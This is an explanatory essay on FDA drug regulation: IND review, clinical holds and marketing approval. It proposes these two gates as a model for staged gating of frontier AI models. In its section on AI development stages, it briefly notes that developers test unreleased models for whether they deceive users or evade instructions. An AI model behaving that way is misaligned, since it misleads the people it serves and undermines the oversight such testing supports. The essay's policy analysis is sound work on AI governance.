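# Investigational New Drug Review and Marketing Approval as a Model for Staged AI Gating

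## The two permissions in US drug law and the stages of an AI model's life

In the United States, a company that develops a new medicine must pass two reviews by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA first reviews the company's plans before anyone in a study takes the drug. Years later, it reviews the study results before the company may sell the drug. The two reviews differ in what the company has to show and in what happens if the agency does nothing.

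Since at least 2017, scholars, and later AI executives, have proposed regulating artificial intelligence on a similar pattern, often under the slogan of an "FDA for AI". Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, complained that the comparison had so far relied on "vague metaphors". The complaint is fair, because "FDA-style" could mean either of the two reviews, or both, and the comparison is hard to judge without knowing which.

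### One compound from laboratory to pharmacy

A company that wants a drug to lower blood pressure would usually begin by screening many chemicals in laboratory animals for signs of a useful effect and picking the most promising for further study. Researchers would then look for harm by giving animals single large doses, and smaller doses over a long period. Nightingale (1981) described this process from inside the FDA in *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation*. The company doesn't need the FDA's permission for any of it.

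The company first needs legal permission when it wants to give the compound to a person. It files an investigational new drug application (IND), which contains the animal results, the chemistry and manufacturing details, and the plan for the first study. The sponsor is whoever files the IND and takes responsibility for the studies. As Carpenter points out, the sponsor need not have discovered the compound.

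The sponsor then waits 30 days. If the FDA does not object in that time, the IND goes into effect and the study may begin. Strictly speaking, the FDA does not approve the IND. It applies a notice-and-wait rule, which lets an activity start after a set period unless the regulator stops it. The FDA stops or delays a study by ordering a clinical hold. The FDA's part of this process is the testing gate. Separately, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that protects research participants, must approve the study before it starts and keep it under review.

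Studies on people usually run in three phases. FDA historian Junod gives typical sizes in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*. Phase 1 explores side effects at different doses in about 20 to 80 people. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in at most a few hundred patients, and Phase 3 enrolls several hundred to several thousand. Nightingale estimated in 1981 that about 90 percent of investigational drugs stopped within the first two phases. Those drugs never reached the marketing gate, so the testing gate was the only one that applied to the volunteers who took them.

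If our compound survives, the sponsor asks for the second permission, to sell the drug. It files a new drug application (NDA) or, for a biological product such as a vaccine, a biologics license application (BLA). An NDA contains full reports of the studies, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The US Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. This is a prior-approval rule, which means the activity may not start until the regulator approves it. If the FDA does not respond to the marketing application, the drug cannot be sold.

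The two gates form one system because studies allowed through the testing gate produce the evidence for the marketing gate. Carpenter uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a regulator requires a firm to experiment on a product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may market it. In Carpenter's account, this link between required experiments and the power to refuse approval separates the FDA's drug review from the many other licences and inspections that governments impose on business.

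### An exemption from the marketing gate

The marketing gate is the older of the two, and the testing gate grew out of an exception to it.

Before 1938, drug makers needed no federal permission. A 1906 law let officials seize adulterated or mislabelled drugs, but only after the drugs had entered trade. In 1937 a company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. It sold the liquid without testing it on animals or people, and more than 100 people died. The FDA could not legally act against a drug for being deadly. Junod explains that the agency's legal ground for seizing the bottles was that the maker had called the product an "elixir", which implied alcohol, though it contained none.

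Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A maker now had to send the FDA an NDA with evidence of safety and wait 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180. If the company heard nothing by then, it could start selling. The marketing gate therefore began as a notice-and-wait rule. Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, became an FDA reviewer in 1960. In a memoir for the FDA, she wrote that reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day of every application, for fear that someone "asleep at the switch" would let a drug through, as she understood had happened once.

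The 1938 Act restricted the shipping of new drugs across state lines. Read literally, it would have stopped makers from sending untested drugs to doctors in other states for the trials needed to produce evidence of safety. Congress therefore told the FDA to write rules exempting drugs "intended solely for investigational use" by qualified experts. Under those rules, the maker had to get a signed statement from each investigator saying that he had adequate facilities and would use the drug himself or direct its use. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, makers could distribute investigational drugs freely to qualified investigators as long as they labelled them as investigational. Although the FDA reviewed every new drug before sale, Nightingale notes that nobody had to tell it when a drug was being tested in humans.

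Much of what companies did under the exemption hardly counted as research. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that a company's physician would leave samples with a local doctor and ask how he liked them. The doctor would write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and they had "all got along fine". Companies then submitted such letters to the FDA as evidence. Junod also quotes the pharmacologist Louis Lasagna, who told a Senate inquiry that it was "shocking" for patients to receive experimental drugs without any FDA regulation.

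### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Kelsey's supervisors gave her the application because she was new and a sleeping pill looked easy to review. She and two colleagues, a chemist and an animal pharmacologist, all found gaps in it. Many of the clinical reports were testimonials. Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for long periods. She and others at the agency reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves, nine months of it might harm a fetus. Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy.

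An application took effect by default after 60 days, but the FDA kept finding Merrell's incomplete, so the period never ran out. On 30 November 1961 the company reported that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug over a possible link to birth defects, and in March 1962 Merrell withdrew its application. The drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, but the marketing gate kept it off the US market.

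American patients had been taking thalidomide anyway. Kelsey had asked Merrell for a list of its investigators and received thirty or forty names. The full list, which the company supplied only in April 1962, had more than 1,000 physicians. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that more than 2.5 million tablets went to over 1,200 physicians, and that about 20,000 patients received the drug, at least 207 of them pregnant. According to Kelsey's memoir for the FDA, most of these physicians were not running serious studies. Merrell had told them that approval was close and that they need not bother much about records. Many of the physicians and many of their patients did not realize that the drug was experimental.

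The missing records made the damage harder to find and stop. When Merrell sent out its first warning in December 1961, it wrote only to the investigators it had named to the FDA, and the other physicians heard nothing until early 1962. FDA staff then had to visit the doctors on the list one by one to collect leftover tablets. Meanwhile, a German researcher who suspected a pattern had written to American hospitals and learned of cases in Cincinnati. He discounted the finding because he believed thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, in which case it should have caused deformities all over the country.

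Kelsey remembered about seventeen affected births in the United States, and in roughly half of them the mother had obtained the drug overseas rather than through the American distribution. Tantibanchachai attributes all seventeen to the Merrell trials, but Kelsey's account is more reliable because she worked on the case. She also thought the count was incomplete, since nobody could trace the miscarriages and stillbirths.

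A gate that only blocks sales does not prevent exposure while the company is testing the product. A testing gate might not have kept thalidomide away from American patients altogether. Animals tolerated large oral doses, partly because they absorbed the drug poorly, and doses that deformed a fetus had almost no effect on the mother. A reviewer considering an IND in 1960 could reasonably have let a study proceed. But the study would have been small, the FDA would have known who held the drug, and a recall could have started in days.

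### How the default rules changed places

News of the thalidomide distribution broke in the summer of 1962 and ended five or six years of fighting over drug law. In August the FDA proposed rules on human testing, using authority over investigational drugs that it had held since 1938 but barely used. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October, and final rules followed in 1963.

A sponsor now had to send the FDA a drug's chemistry, its animal results and the study plan before giving the drug to anyone. It had to name investigators as it added them, report at least once a year, and tell the agency immediately of any alarming side effect. Investigators had to keep records and, through a late amendment by Senator Jacob Javits, obtain their patients' consent. Each of these duties seems to be a response to the thalidomide case.

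The sponsor's filing was originally called a "notice of claimed investigational exemption for a new drug", which FDA staff shortened to IND to match NDA. The old title describes the filing better than the modern one because the sponsor claims an exemption from the ban on shipping unapproved drugs, and the FDA may contest that claim.

In the same amendments, Congress abolished the 60-day default at the marketing gate. The FDA now had to approve each drug before its maker could sell it, and the maker had to show that the drug was effective as well as safe. The notice-and-wait rule survived at the gate to human studies. By 1981, when Nightingale described the system, a sponsor had to wait 30 days before starting those studies.

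The testing gate took its present form in 1987, when the FDA rewrote its IND rules and set out the grounds and procedure for clinical holds, which had until then been a matter of agency practice. Officials defended the informality of the procedure in the preamble to the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, explaining that studies could begin 30 days after notice, which left reviewers little time to decide. Ten years later Congress wrote both the 30-day wait and the clinical hold into statute, in section 117 of *105th Congress Public Law 115*, the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997.

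### From training run to public release

An AI model also passes through stages before the public can use it, though they differ from a drug's. The models discussed here are frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current capability. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

In pretraining, the developer starts with weights that encode nothing and feeds the model enormous quantities of text, computer code and often images. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it continues text more readily than it follows instructions.

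Post-training turns the model into something people can work with. Engineers train it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by acting and being scored. For instance, it might try to repair a faulty program. Automatic tests check the repair, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. During reinforcement learning, the model is therefore already running code and using software tools, normally inside a computing environment that the developer has closed off from the outside world.

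Internal testing means running the unreleased model to evaluate it. Staff, sometimes with invited outsiders, check how well it performs ordinary tasks, whether it could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its users or evades its instructions. They can start before training ends, because a developer can save a copy of the weights at any point and test that copy.

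Internal use means using the model for the company's own work, such as writing software, running experiments and analysing data. It differs from testing in its purpose. An engineer who asks the model to fix a bug to see whether it can is testing it, while one who asks because the bug needs fixing is using it. Code repaired this way may end up in systems that other people depend on.

In a limited release, the developer gives access to selected outside users, such as a few business customers or security researchers. A general release opens the model to the public. If the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and offers the model through an app or a programming interface, it can withdraw the model later, but it cannot recall copies of weights that it has published for anyone to download.

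These stages overlap far more than the phases of drug development do. A company may use a model internally while testing continues, and may keep training it after general release. A drug's active molecule stays the same from the first animal study to the pharmacy, and Carpenter lists such an identifiable unit among the conditions that approval regulation depends on. An AI model's weights, however, change with each further round of training, and one pretrained model can become the basis of many products.

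The general release of an AI model looks most like the sale of a drug, which requires marketing approval, but even this match is uneven. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds the best match for FDA-style review in particular applications of AI, where a reviewer can check whether a product is safe and does its job. The institute's researchers doubted that anyone could list in advance the possible harms of the general-purpose model underneath.

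The testing gate is harder to place, because it is unclear which stage of an AI model's life, if any, corresponds to a clinical trial. A trial produces the evidence on which the FDA will later decide, and it also exposes people to a product that the agency has not yet found safe. Drug researchers cannot separate the two, because they cannot learn what a drug does to people without giving it to people. An AI developer, by contrast, can collect a good deal of evidence in a closed environment without involving the public. It can also put an untested model to work among its own staff and systems and collect hardly any evidence.

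## Permission to test: the IND and the clinical hold

A company needs an IND before the first person takes its drug. The eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, part 312 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the FDA's rules on investigational drugs. The rules cover any experiment that gives a drug to "one or more human subjects", so even a study with one volunteer needs an IND. Test-tube and laboratory animal studies do not need one. Neither does a doctor who prescribes an approved drug for an unapproved purpose, because the rules do not treat ordinary medical practice as an experiment.

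### What the sponsor files

Suppose the company with the blood-pressure compound has its animal results and wants to try the drug in healthy volunteers. Its IND opens with a form on which the company promises not to start until the IND is in effect and to have an IRB review every study. The company also names the people who will monitor the study and evaluate safety information. It then outlines its plan for the coming year, including the condition it wants to treat, the kinds of trials it intends to run, a rough number of patients, and any serious risk that the animal work suggests.

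Most of the safety argument is in the section on pharmacology and toxicology. The sponsor describes how animals absorb and excrete the compound, what harm it caused and at what doses. It supplies a full table of the data for each toxicology study it relies on to justify the human trial. It must also explain why it has "concluded that it is reasonably safe" to go ahead, name the people who reached that conclusion and state their qualifications. The sponsor therefore makes the first judgment about safety, and the FDA decides whether to contest it.

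The manufacturing section covers what is in the drug, who makes it and how, and how the maker checks its identity, strength and purity. The sponsor also needs evidence that the drug will stay stable throughout the trial. The FDA expects manufacturing methods to change during development, so it does not ask for final specifications at this stage.

The protocol is the plan for one study. It specifies who may take part, the doses and duration of treatment, and how doctors will watch for harm. For a first study in humans, an outline is enough as long as it is detailed on the points critical to safety, such as blood tests and checks of vital signs. Later protocols must describe every aspect of the study.

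The investigator's brochure is written for the doctors who will give the drug. It describes the drug's effects in animals and in any earlier human studies, the side effects to expect and the precautions to take. If the drug has been on sale abroad, the IND must also list any country that withdrew it for reasons that might concern safety or effectiveness.

How much information the sponsor must submit depends on how new the drug is, what its suspected risks are and how far testing has gone. A trial lasting a few days needs less supporting evidence than one lasting months.

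### Thirty days, and what silence means

The 30-day waiting period starts when the FDA receives the IND, but section 312.40 of the rules lets the agency tell the sponsor that it may begin sooner. If the sponsor hears nothing within the 30 days, it may then ship the drug and the investigators may start giving it to people, provided that the IRB has approved the study.

FDA's drug centre instructs its staff in *IND Clinical Holds* (2018) to review every new IND within 30 days, so an application that draws no response should still have been reviewed. Reviewers who want a hold must file their reasons by day 30, while those who see no need for one have until day 60 to finish their written reviews. A volunteer may therefore receive the first dose while an FDA toxicologist is still writing up why that was acceptable.

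In guidance from 2000, the FDA wrote that an IND is "either allowed to proceed or placed on clinical hold". The FDA does not "approve" an IND, although people often say it does. A sponsor with an IND in effect still may not promote the drug as safe or effective or sell it commercially. It must label the drug as limited to investigational use, and it needs the FDA's written authorization before charging trial participants for it.

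During the 30 days and afterwards, FDA reviewers can send the sponsor criticisms and ask for more data. The sponsor is free to ignore these comments unless they come with a hold order. A reviewer who thinks a study is unwise has to let it start if they cannot establish legal grounds for a hold.

### One IND for several phases

One IND can cover every phase of testing, so a sponsor does not need a new one for each phase. The phases may also overlap.

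In Phase 1, a few dozen patients or healthy volunteers take the drug. Researchers study how the body processes it and what side effects appear as the dose rises, and they need to learn enough to design a sound Phase 2. Phase 2 includes up to several hundred patients with the condition the drug is meant to treat, and usually compares them with a control group. Phase 3 can involve thousands of people. By then there is some evidence that the drug works, and researchers are collecting the information the FDA will need to weigh its benefits against its risks and doctors will need on the label.

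To add a study under an existing IND, the sponsor files a protocol amendment with the FDA and gets an IRB's approval, in either order. It may then begin the study without a second 30-day wait. A later trial in 3,000 patients can therefore lawfully start on the day the FDA receives its protocol, if the IRB has already approved it, even though a first trial in 20 volunteers has to wait 30 days.

Changes to a study under way go through the same steps if they significantly affect participants' safety, as a higher dose would. In Phases 2 and 3, the sponsor must also file an amendment for significant changes to the study's scope or scientific quality. If participants are in immediate danger, the sponsor can change the protocol at once and notify the FDA afterwards.

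A company planning an expensive Phase 3 trial can ask the FDA for an "end-of-Phase 2" meeting, where the two sides try to agree on the trial's design. The FDA records any agreement in the minutes and, unless the science changes significantly, will presume that a study run on those terms has an adequate design for marketing approval. The meeting is optional, but companies have good reason to request it because the FDA will later decide whether they can market the drug. A law that required AI developers to get new permission before each larger round of testing would be stricter, in this respect, than the drug law it copied.

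### Review boards, consent and safety reports

A trial cannot start until an institutional review board (IRB) approves it, even if the FDA raises no objection. Under the FDA's rules, an IRB has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. They judge whether the risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits participants may receive and the knowledge the study may produce. A first trial in humans is therefore subject to a 30-day notice-and-wait rule at the FDA and a prior-approval rule at the IRB.

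Investigators must also obtain each participant's informed consent. There are narrow exceptions, such as certain emergency research, for which the sponsor needs the FDA's written authorization. Investigators must explain what the study involves, its foreseeable risks and any alternative treatments, and make clear that the drug is experimental and that the participant can leave at any time.

Once the study is running, the sponsor must report certain harms to the FDA by fixed deadlines, mainly suspected side effects that are both serious and unexpected. "Serious" covers death, hospital admission, lasting disability, birth defects and similar outcomes. "Unexpected" means that the investigator's brochure does not list the effect, or lists only a milder or vaguer version of it. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes.

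The sponsor has to report such an event only if there is some evidence that the drug caused it. One case is enough if the injury is rare and known to be strongly associated with drugs, as some liver injuries are. A heart attack in a trial of elderly heart patients is usually not enough by itself, because some of those patients would have had heart attacks anyway. The sponsor then has to compare how often heart attacks occur with and without the drug.

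The sponsor has 15 calendar days to report an event after deciding that it qualifies. If an unexpected reaction kills a participant or puts one at immediate risk of death, the sponsor must notify the FDA within 7 calendar days of first receiving the information, so it cannot spend weeks deciding whether a death qualifies.

The 15-day rule also covers worrying results from animal tests and from studies run by others, including those abroad. The sponsor must send these reports to the FDA and to every investigator to whom it supplies the drug. That requirement would have covered the doctors whom Merrell's first thalidomide warning did not reach.

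### The grounds for a hold

The FDA can order a clinical hold at any time, so a safety report may lead it to stop a study that it allowed to proceed months earlier. The grounds for a hold depend on the study's phase.

The FDA can place a Phase 1 study on clinical hold on any of five grounds. Four of these are that the study would expose people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", that the investigators are not qualified to run it, that the investigator's brochure is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete, and that the IND does not contain enough information to assess the risks. The last of these matters a great deal in practice, because it lets the FDA stop a study without showing that the drug is dangerous.

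FDA's *Clinical hold for products intended for life threatening conditions* (2000) added the fifth, more specialised ground. If a drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, the sponsor generally may not exclude men or women who have the disease merely because the drug might harm their fertility or a future child.

The same five grounds apply in Phases 2 and 3, where the FDA can also hold a study whose plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". An example might be a trial too small to detect the effect being studied.

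The 1987 rules let the FDA stop a Phase 2 trial for bad design, but not a Phase 1 trial. Commenters on the draft rules disagreed about this distinction, and the FDA answered them in the preamble. One argued that nobody can judge whether a study is safe without also judging its science, so the FDA should be able to stop Phase 1 trials for bad design too. Several others thought the FDA should not stop a study in any phase just because it disliked the science.

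The FDA rejected both positions. It wrote that a hold for bad design in the later phases spares people the risks of a study with no scientific or regulatory value, and saves the company from finishing a trial that could not support approval. But a hold is also costly and disruptive, so the agency chose the words "clearly deficient" to place "a substantial burden" on itself. It would have to show that the flaw was critical to the study's purpose.

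In Phase 1 the agency left study design to the sponsor because it wanted to avoid impeding innovation at an early stage. It admitted that some poor studies would go ahead, but it expected them to be few and the danger to be small, since it would still review each one for safety. This approach is reasonable when a study has a few dozen participants and an IRB has also reviewed it, but some volunteers still take risks for results that may be useless.

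Some studies could not produce firm evidence, for instance because they have no proper comparison group. The FDA can also hold such a study if it is drawing patients away from a well-controlled trial, or if good trials have already strongly suggested that the drug does not work. These holds protect the gathering of evidence as much as the participants. If competition for patients is the only problem, the agency would ordinarily stop new enrolment and let patients already on the drug continue.

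### How the FDA imposes and lifts a hold

The director of the FDA division reviewing the drug decides whether to impose a clinical hold and cannot delegate that decision to subordinates. Unless participants are in immediate and serious danger, FDA staff must first try to settle the problem with the sponsor. If that fails, the director can impose the hold by telephone with a brief explanation. The FDA must send a full written explanation within 30 days.

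A clinical hold can quickly stop a project that may have cost millions, and some commenters in 1987 wanted more protection for sponsors. One asked for 48 hours' notice of a safety hold and longer notice of any other kind. Another proposed that no hold take effect until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, including a formal hearing, unless participants' safety or rights were at stake. The FDA refused, pointing out that its reviewers had a 30-day limit and that sponsors could later change a study's direction by amendment without waiting.

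A regulator that lets activities begin without its approval needs a fast way to stop them. If a stop order took months to take effect, a study would start by default and might be over before the hearing.

A full hold stops all the studies under an IND. A partial hold stops only some of them, or part of one. For example, the FDA might allow low doses but not high ones. The agency tries to limit a hold to the part of the research with the problem. When a commenter worried that one unqualified investigator out of six could stop a whole study, the FDA replied that it would ordinarily stop only that investigator's part.

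When the FDA puts an ongoing study on hold, the sponsor may not enrol anyone new. Patients already in the study are supposed to come off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue in the interest of their safety. *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), a guide from the National Institutes of Health for companies it funds, explains that the FDA may allow this if the potential benefits of continued treatment outweigh the risks.

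To get a hold lifted, the sponsor must send a "complete response", one that addresses every deficiency in the FDA's letter, whether or not it resolves them all. The FDA then has 30 days to answer in writing. It can keep the hold, lift it, or replace a full hold with a partial one.

A clinical hold replaces a notice-and-wait rule with a prior-approval rule for the study it covers. A study can normally begin if the FDA does not object, but once on hold it stays stopped until the FDA allows it to proceed, even if the agency misses its own 30-day deadline.

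A sponsor that disagrees can ask the FDA to reconsider, and the agency may bring in outside experts. Before 1987, the FDA tried a more formal appeals process for over a year, but sponsors rarely used it successfully, and the agency dropped it.

### A hold with dates

Suppose the FDA receives the IND for the blood-pressure drug on 2 June 2025. If the agency does nothing, the study can start on 2 July. The sponsor wants volunteers to take the drug daily for four weeks, but it has dosed animals for only two weeks. Some of the animals developed kidney damage, and the protocol includes no kidney tests. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists both kinds of problem as typical reasons for a hold.

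On 20 June an FDA team leader calls the company. The company could probably avoid a hold by adding the kidney tests and cutting the trial to two weeks, but it declines because it wants four weeks of data. On 30 June the division director calls to impose a full hold. The FDA has until 30 July to explain the hold in writing. In a letter that arrives on 21 July, it asks for a four-week animal study and a revised protocol.

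The company runs the animal study and sends the results on 1 December, but forgets to include the revised protocol. FDA staff have 14 days to tell a sponsor that its response is incomplete, and they do so on 11 December. Because the response is incomplete, the FDA's 30-day period for answering it has not started.

The missing protocol reaches the FDA on 5 January 2026, completing the company's response, so the FDA must answer by 4 February. On 2 February the director replaces the full hold with a partial one. The company may give volunteers the two lower doses, but it must show the FDA the kidney results before anyone takes the highest. Once the IRB has approved the new protocol, the first volunteer can take the drug, about seven months later than planned. The FDA's review accounted for only a small part of the delay, most of which the company spent producing evidence it did not have in June.

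A hold in mid-trial can move much faster. BioCentury's *Tosedostat* (2013) reported that in June 2013 the FDA stopped enrolment in trials of the leukaemia drug tosedostat after a patient taking it died of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The FDA asked the company, Cell Therapeutics, for more data on the death, a review of every heart problem, however mild, in patients who had taken the drug, and a new analysis of benefits and risks. The patient had been in a trial sponsored by an outside investigator, but the hold also covered other trials of the drug.

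### Ending an IND

If every study under an IND stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the IND inactive. After five years of inactivity, the FDA may terminate the IND, which ends all the studies and requires the sponsor to recall or otherwise deal with the unused drug.

The FDA can also terminate an IND for misconduct, such as when the sponsor lied in the application, promoted the drug commercially or failed to report serious side effects. In Phases 2 and 3, it can also do so if there is convincing evidence that the drug does not work.

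Terminating an IND takes longer than imposing a hold. The FDA must first propose the termination and give the sponsor 30 days to respond, and if it rejects the response it must offer a hearing. The agency can terminate first and offer the hearing afterwards only when a study presents "an immediate and substantial danger to the health of individuals." Sponsors therefore have more procedural protection against termination than against a hold that might last just as long.

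### How often the FDA holds a study, and why

In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first-time INDs, about half from companies and half from academic and other researchers. It put 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold within the first 30 days.

Problems with the clinical plan appeared in 67 of the hold letters, problems with product quality in 60, and problems with animal toxicology in 39. Many letters gave more than one reason. In 62 of the 67 clinical cases, the main problem was missing safeguards, such as rules for when to stop giving a participant the drug. Few of the clinical problems involved harm the drug had already caused in people. Seven sponsors had submitted an IND with all or most of the manufacturing section missing.

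Most of these failings were fixable. Within a year, 64 of the 125 INDs had come off hold, after a median of 111 days. Including the INDs that the FDA never held, more than 95 percent of the year's applications had gone into effect.

The figure understates the testing gate's effect. It leaves out problems that sponsors fixed after a telephone call in the first 30 days, as well as anything they did beforehand because they knew a reviewer would be reading. It also doesn't measure how many injuries the holds prevented, since nobody ran those studies as first proposed.

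The rate for cancer drugs is similar. The blog Awesome Capital (2024) reported an FDA analysis of INDs submitted from 2014 to 2017 for 956 cancer products. The agency placed 75 of them, or about 8 percent, on hold, and two thirds of those holds came before Phase 1 began. The usual concerns were safety, the starting dose, how fast to raise it, and who could take part.

INDs for plant-based drugs do worse at the first review. About a quarter of the 739 that the FDA received through 2020 ended in a hold or a withdrawal at that stage, according to *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management*. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 8.9 percent because it includes withdrawals.

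The total number of holds has grown. The Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023) summarised a *Wall Street Journal* count based partly on records obtained under freedom-of-information law. The FDA ordered an average of 557 holds a year in the five years before 2017, 664 a year from 2017 to 2021, and 747 in 2022 up to mid-December. Part of the increase reflects more research. According to Awesome Capital, holds rose by 66 percent from 2014 to 2021, while applications rose by 43 percent.

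Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* found that holds on cell and gene therapies, which a different FDA centre reviews, were falling while holds on drugs had reached a 12-year high. Clinical Leader (2024) reported that the Pink Sheet's count of holds on these therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022, although many people think such holds are very common.

Public announcements evidently miss a large share of clinical holds. Using public information, Clinical Leader could identify only about 136 cell and gene therapy trials put on hold since January 2020, although the FDA ordered 70 holds in 2022 alone. One reason is that only publicly traded companies have to disclose a hold, according to a study by Venkatesh and Pacifici reported by CGTLive (2024).

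Publicly disclosed holds look different from those in the 2013 figures. Of 39 holds that companies disclosed for cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021, 29 concerned toxicity. Among 33 announced holds on cell and gene therapies from 2020 to 2022, the most common trigger was a patient's death or another adverse event, and the FDA most often asked for changes to the protocol. It lifted about 80 percent of those holds, after an average of 6.2 months. Disclosure rules probably explain some of the contrast, since a death in a trial matters more to shareholders than a missing certificate. Timing also matters, because reviewers can judge only the sponsor's preparations before a first trial, and evidence of a drug's effects on people comes after the study has begun.

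## Permission to sell, and why the law uses two standards

Suppose the company with the blood-pressure drug finishes its Phase 3 trials, and patients who took the drug did better than those who did not. The company is still not allowed to sell the drug until "the date of approval," according to the eCFR's *Approval of an NDA and an ANDA*.

Congress put both gates in the same section of the U.S. Code, *New drugs*, but treated doubt differently at each.

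### What the applicant has to prove

Congress listed seven grounds on which the FDA must refuse an NDA, and three of them concern safety. The agency must refuse if the company did not test safety adequately, if the results fail to show that the drug is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. A company therefore cannot win approval just because nobody has found any harm.

The FDA must also refuse approval if there is no "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect its label claims. Congress defined this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. The remaining grounds for refusal cover poor manufacturing, missing patent information and a misleading label.

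The eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA* gives the agency's own list of twenty grounds. They include an untrue statement of a material fact and an unexplained failure to report a study that the company sponsored. The FDA can also refuse an application because a trial broke the rules on consent or review boards and left participants inadequately protected. A company that breaks the rules at the testing gate can therefore be denied approval years later at the marketing gate.

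The law requires that biological products be shown to be "safe, pure, and potent". The FDA has long read "potent" to include effectiveness and generally expects substantial evidence of effectiveness for a biologics license application (BLA) too, as it explains in its June 2026 draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*.

An adequate and well-controlled study has to separate the drug's effect from everything else that might make patients better. Blood pressure goes up and down by itself. Patients may relax once they believe they are getting treatment, and a nurse who knows who took the drug may record lower readings for those patients than the dial shows. So the company assigns patients at random to the drug or a dummy pill, keeps patients and staff from knowing who got which, and chooses the main measurement and the statistical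 analysis in advance.

A well-designed trial can still fail to meet the standard if it is conducted poorly. If many patients drop out, those who remain may be the ones who felt better. Side effects can also reveal who is on the drug, so the trial is no longer blinded.

The effect must also be large enough to matter to patients. A very large trial might detect a drop in blood pressure too small to help anyone. But the FDA may accept a small effect if the drug prevents deaths or irreversible damage.

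### Benefit against risk, for a stated use

All drugs have side effects, so the FDA calls a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks when people use it as the label directs. The riskier the drug, the larger and more certain its benefit must be. The FDA might accept a chance of serious liver damage in a drug for an otherwise fatal cancer, but it would probably reject our blood-pressure drug for the same risk.

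The statutory standard is the same for every drug, but the FDA applies it flexibly. For a life-threatening disease with no good treatment, it may accept more uncertainty about whether a drug works, because patients would also die if it refused or delayed an effective one. The agency says in draft guidance that many patients with such diseases are willing to accept that uncertainty.

Approval covers only the uses on the label. If the company later wants to sell its drug for heart failure, it needs evidence for that use too, although its earlier trials may help. But doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, so the people who take it are often a wider group than the one the FDA considered.

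### One pivotal trial or two

For decades the FDA normally expected two adequate and well-controlled trials, often called pivotal trials, before approving a drug. Congress loosened the statute in 1997 to let the agency accept one such trial plus "confirmatory evidence". Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes that the statute has not required two trials since then, but they remained the agency's usual practice.

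On 18 February 2026, FDA Commissioner Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's biologics centre, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial with confirmatory evidence was now the default. Makary left the agency in May, but the FDA still issued the draft guidance in June. The draft, which was open for comment until 22 September, does not bind the agency or anyone else.

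Under the draft, a company relying on a single trial needs either strong confirmatory evidence or a "highly persuasive" trial. Strong confirmatory evidence would usually come from other well-controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of approved drugs that work in the same way. A highly persuasive trial would enrol a broad range of patients at several sites, measure something important such as death or irreversible harm, and produce consistent results across secondary measures and groups of patients. If the trial meets this standard, the early-phase results that justified running it may be enough confirmation.

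FDA reviewers can still recommend a second trial, for instance if the first left out age groups who will take the drug or was too small to assess safety. But *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that the agency may now have to justify asking for one.

One reason to require a second trial is that a useless drug can pass a single trial by luck. Researchers commonly set the statistical threshold so that the chance of this is 2.5 percent. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial detects 90 percent of the working ones. Then 90 working drugs pass, along with about 22 of the 900 useless ones, so about one in five of the drugs that pass is useless. If each drug has to pass two independent trials, 81 working drugs pass and, on average, fewer than one useless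 drug does.

If half of the 1,000 drugs work, only about one in 37 of those that pass a single trial is useless. The FDA accounts for this in the draft, warning that the usual bar may be too low for a single trial of a drug that probably doesn't work, for instance because scientists don't understand the disease well. The FDA may also accept a lower bar when flexibility is warranted.

Two trials with the same design can share the same flaw, so the arithmetic somewhat overstates the strength of their combined evidence. The FDA notes in the draft that two trials of different designs may be more convincing than an exact repeat.

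According to AJMC, a managed-care journal, the change should affect drugs for common diseases most, because rare-disease and cancer drugs were already often approved on one trial. In BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, for example, a cancer-drug developer recalled never having run two trials for an approval since a debate on the question in the 1990s. Our blood-pressure drug treats a common disease, so the new default could make a difference for it.

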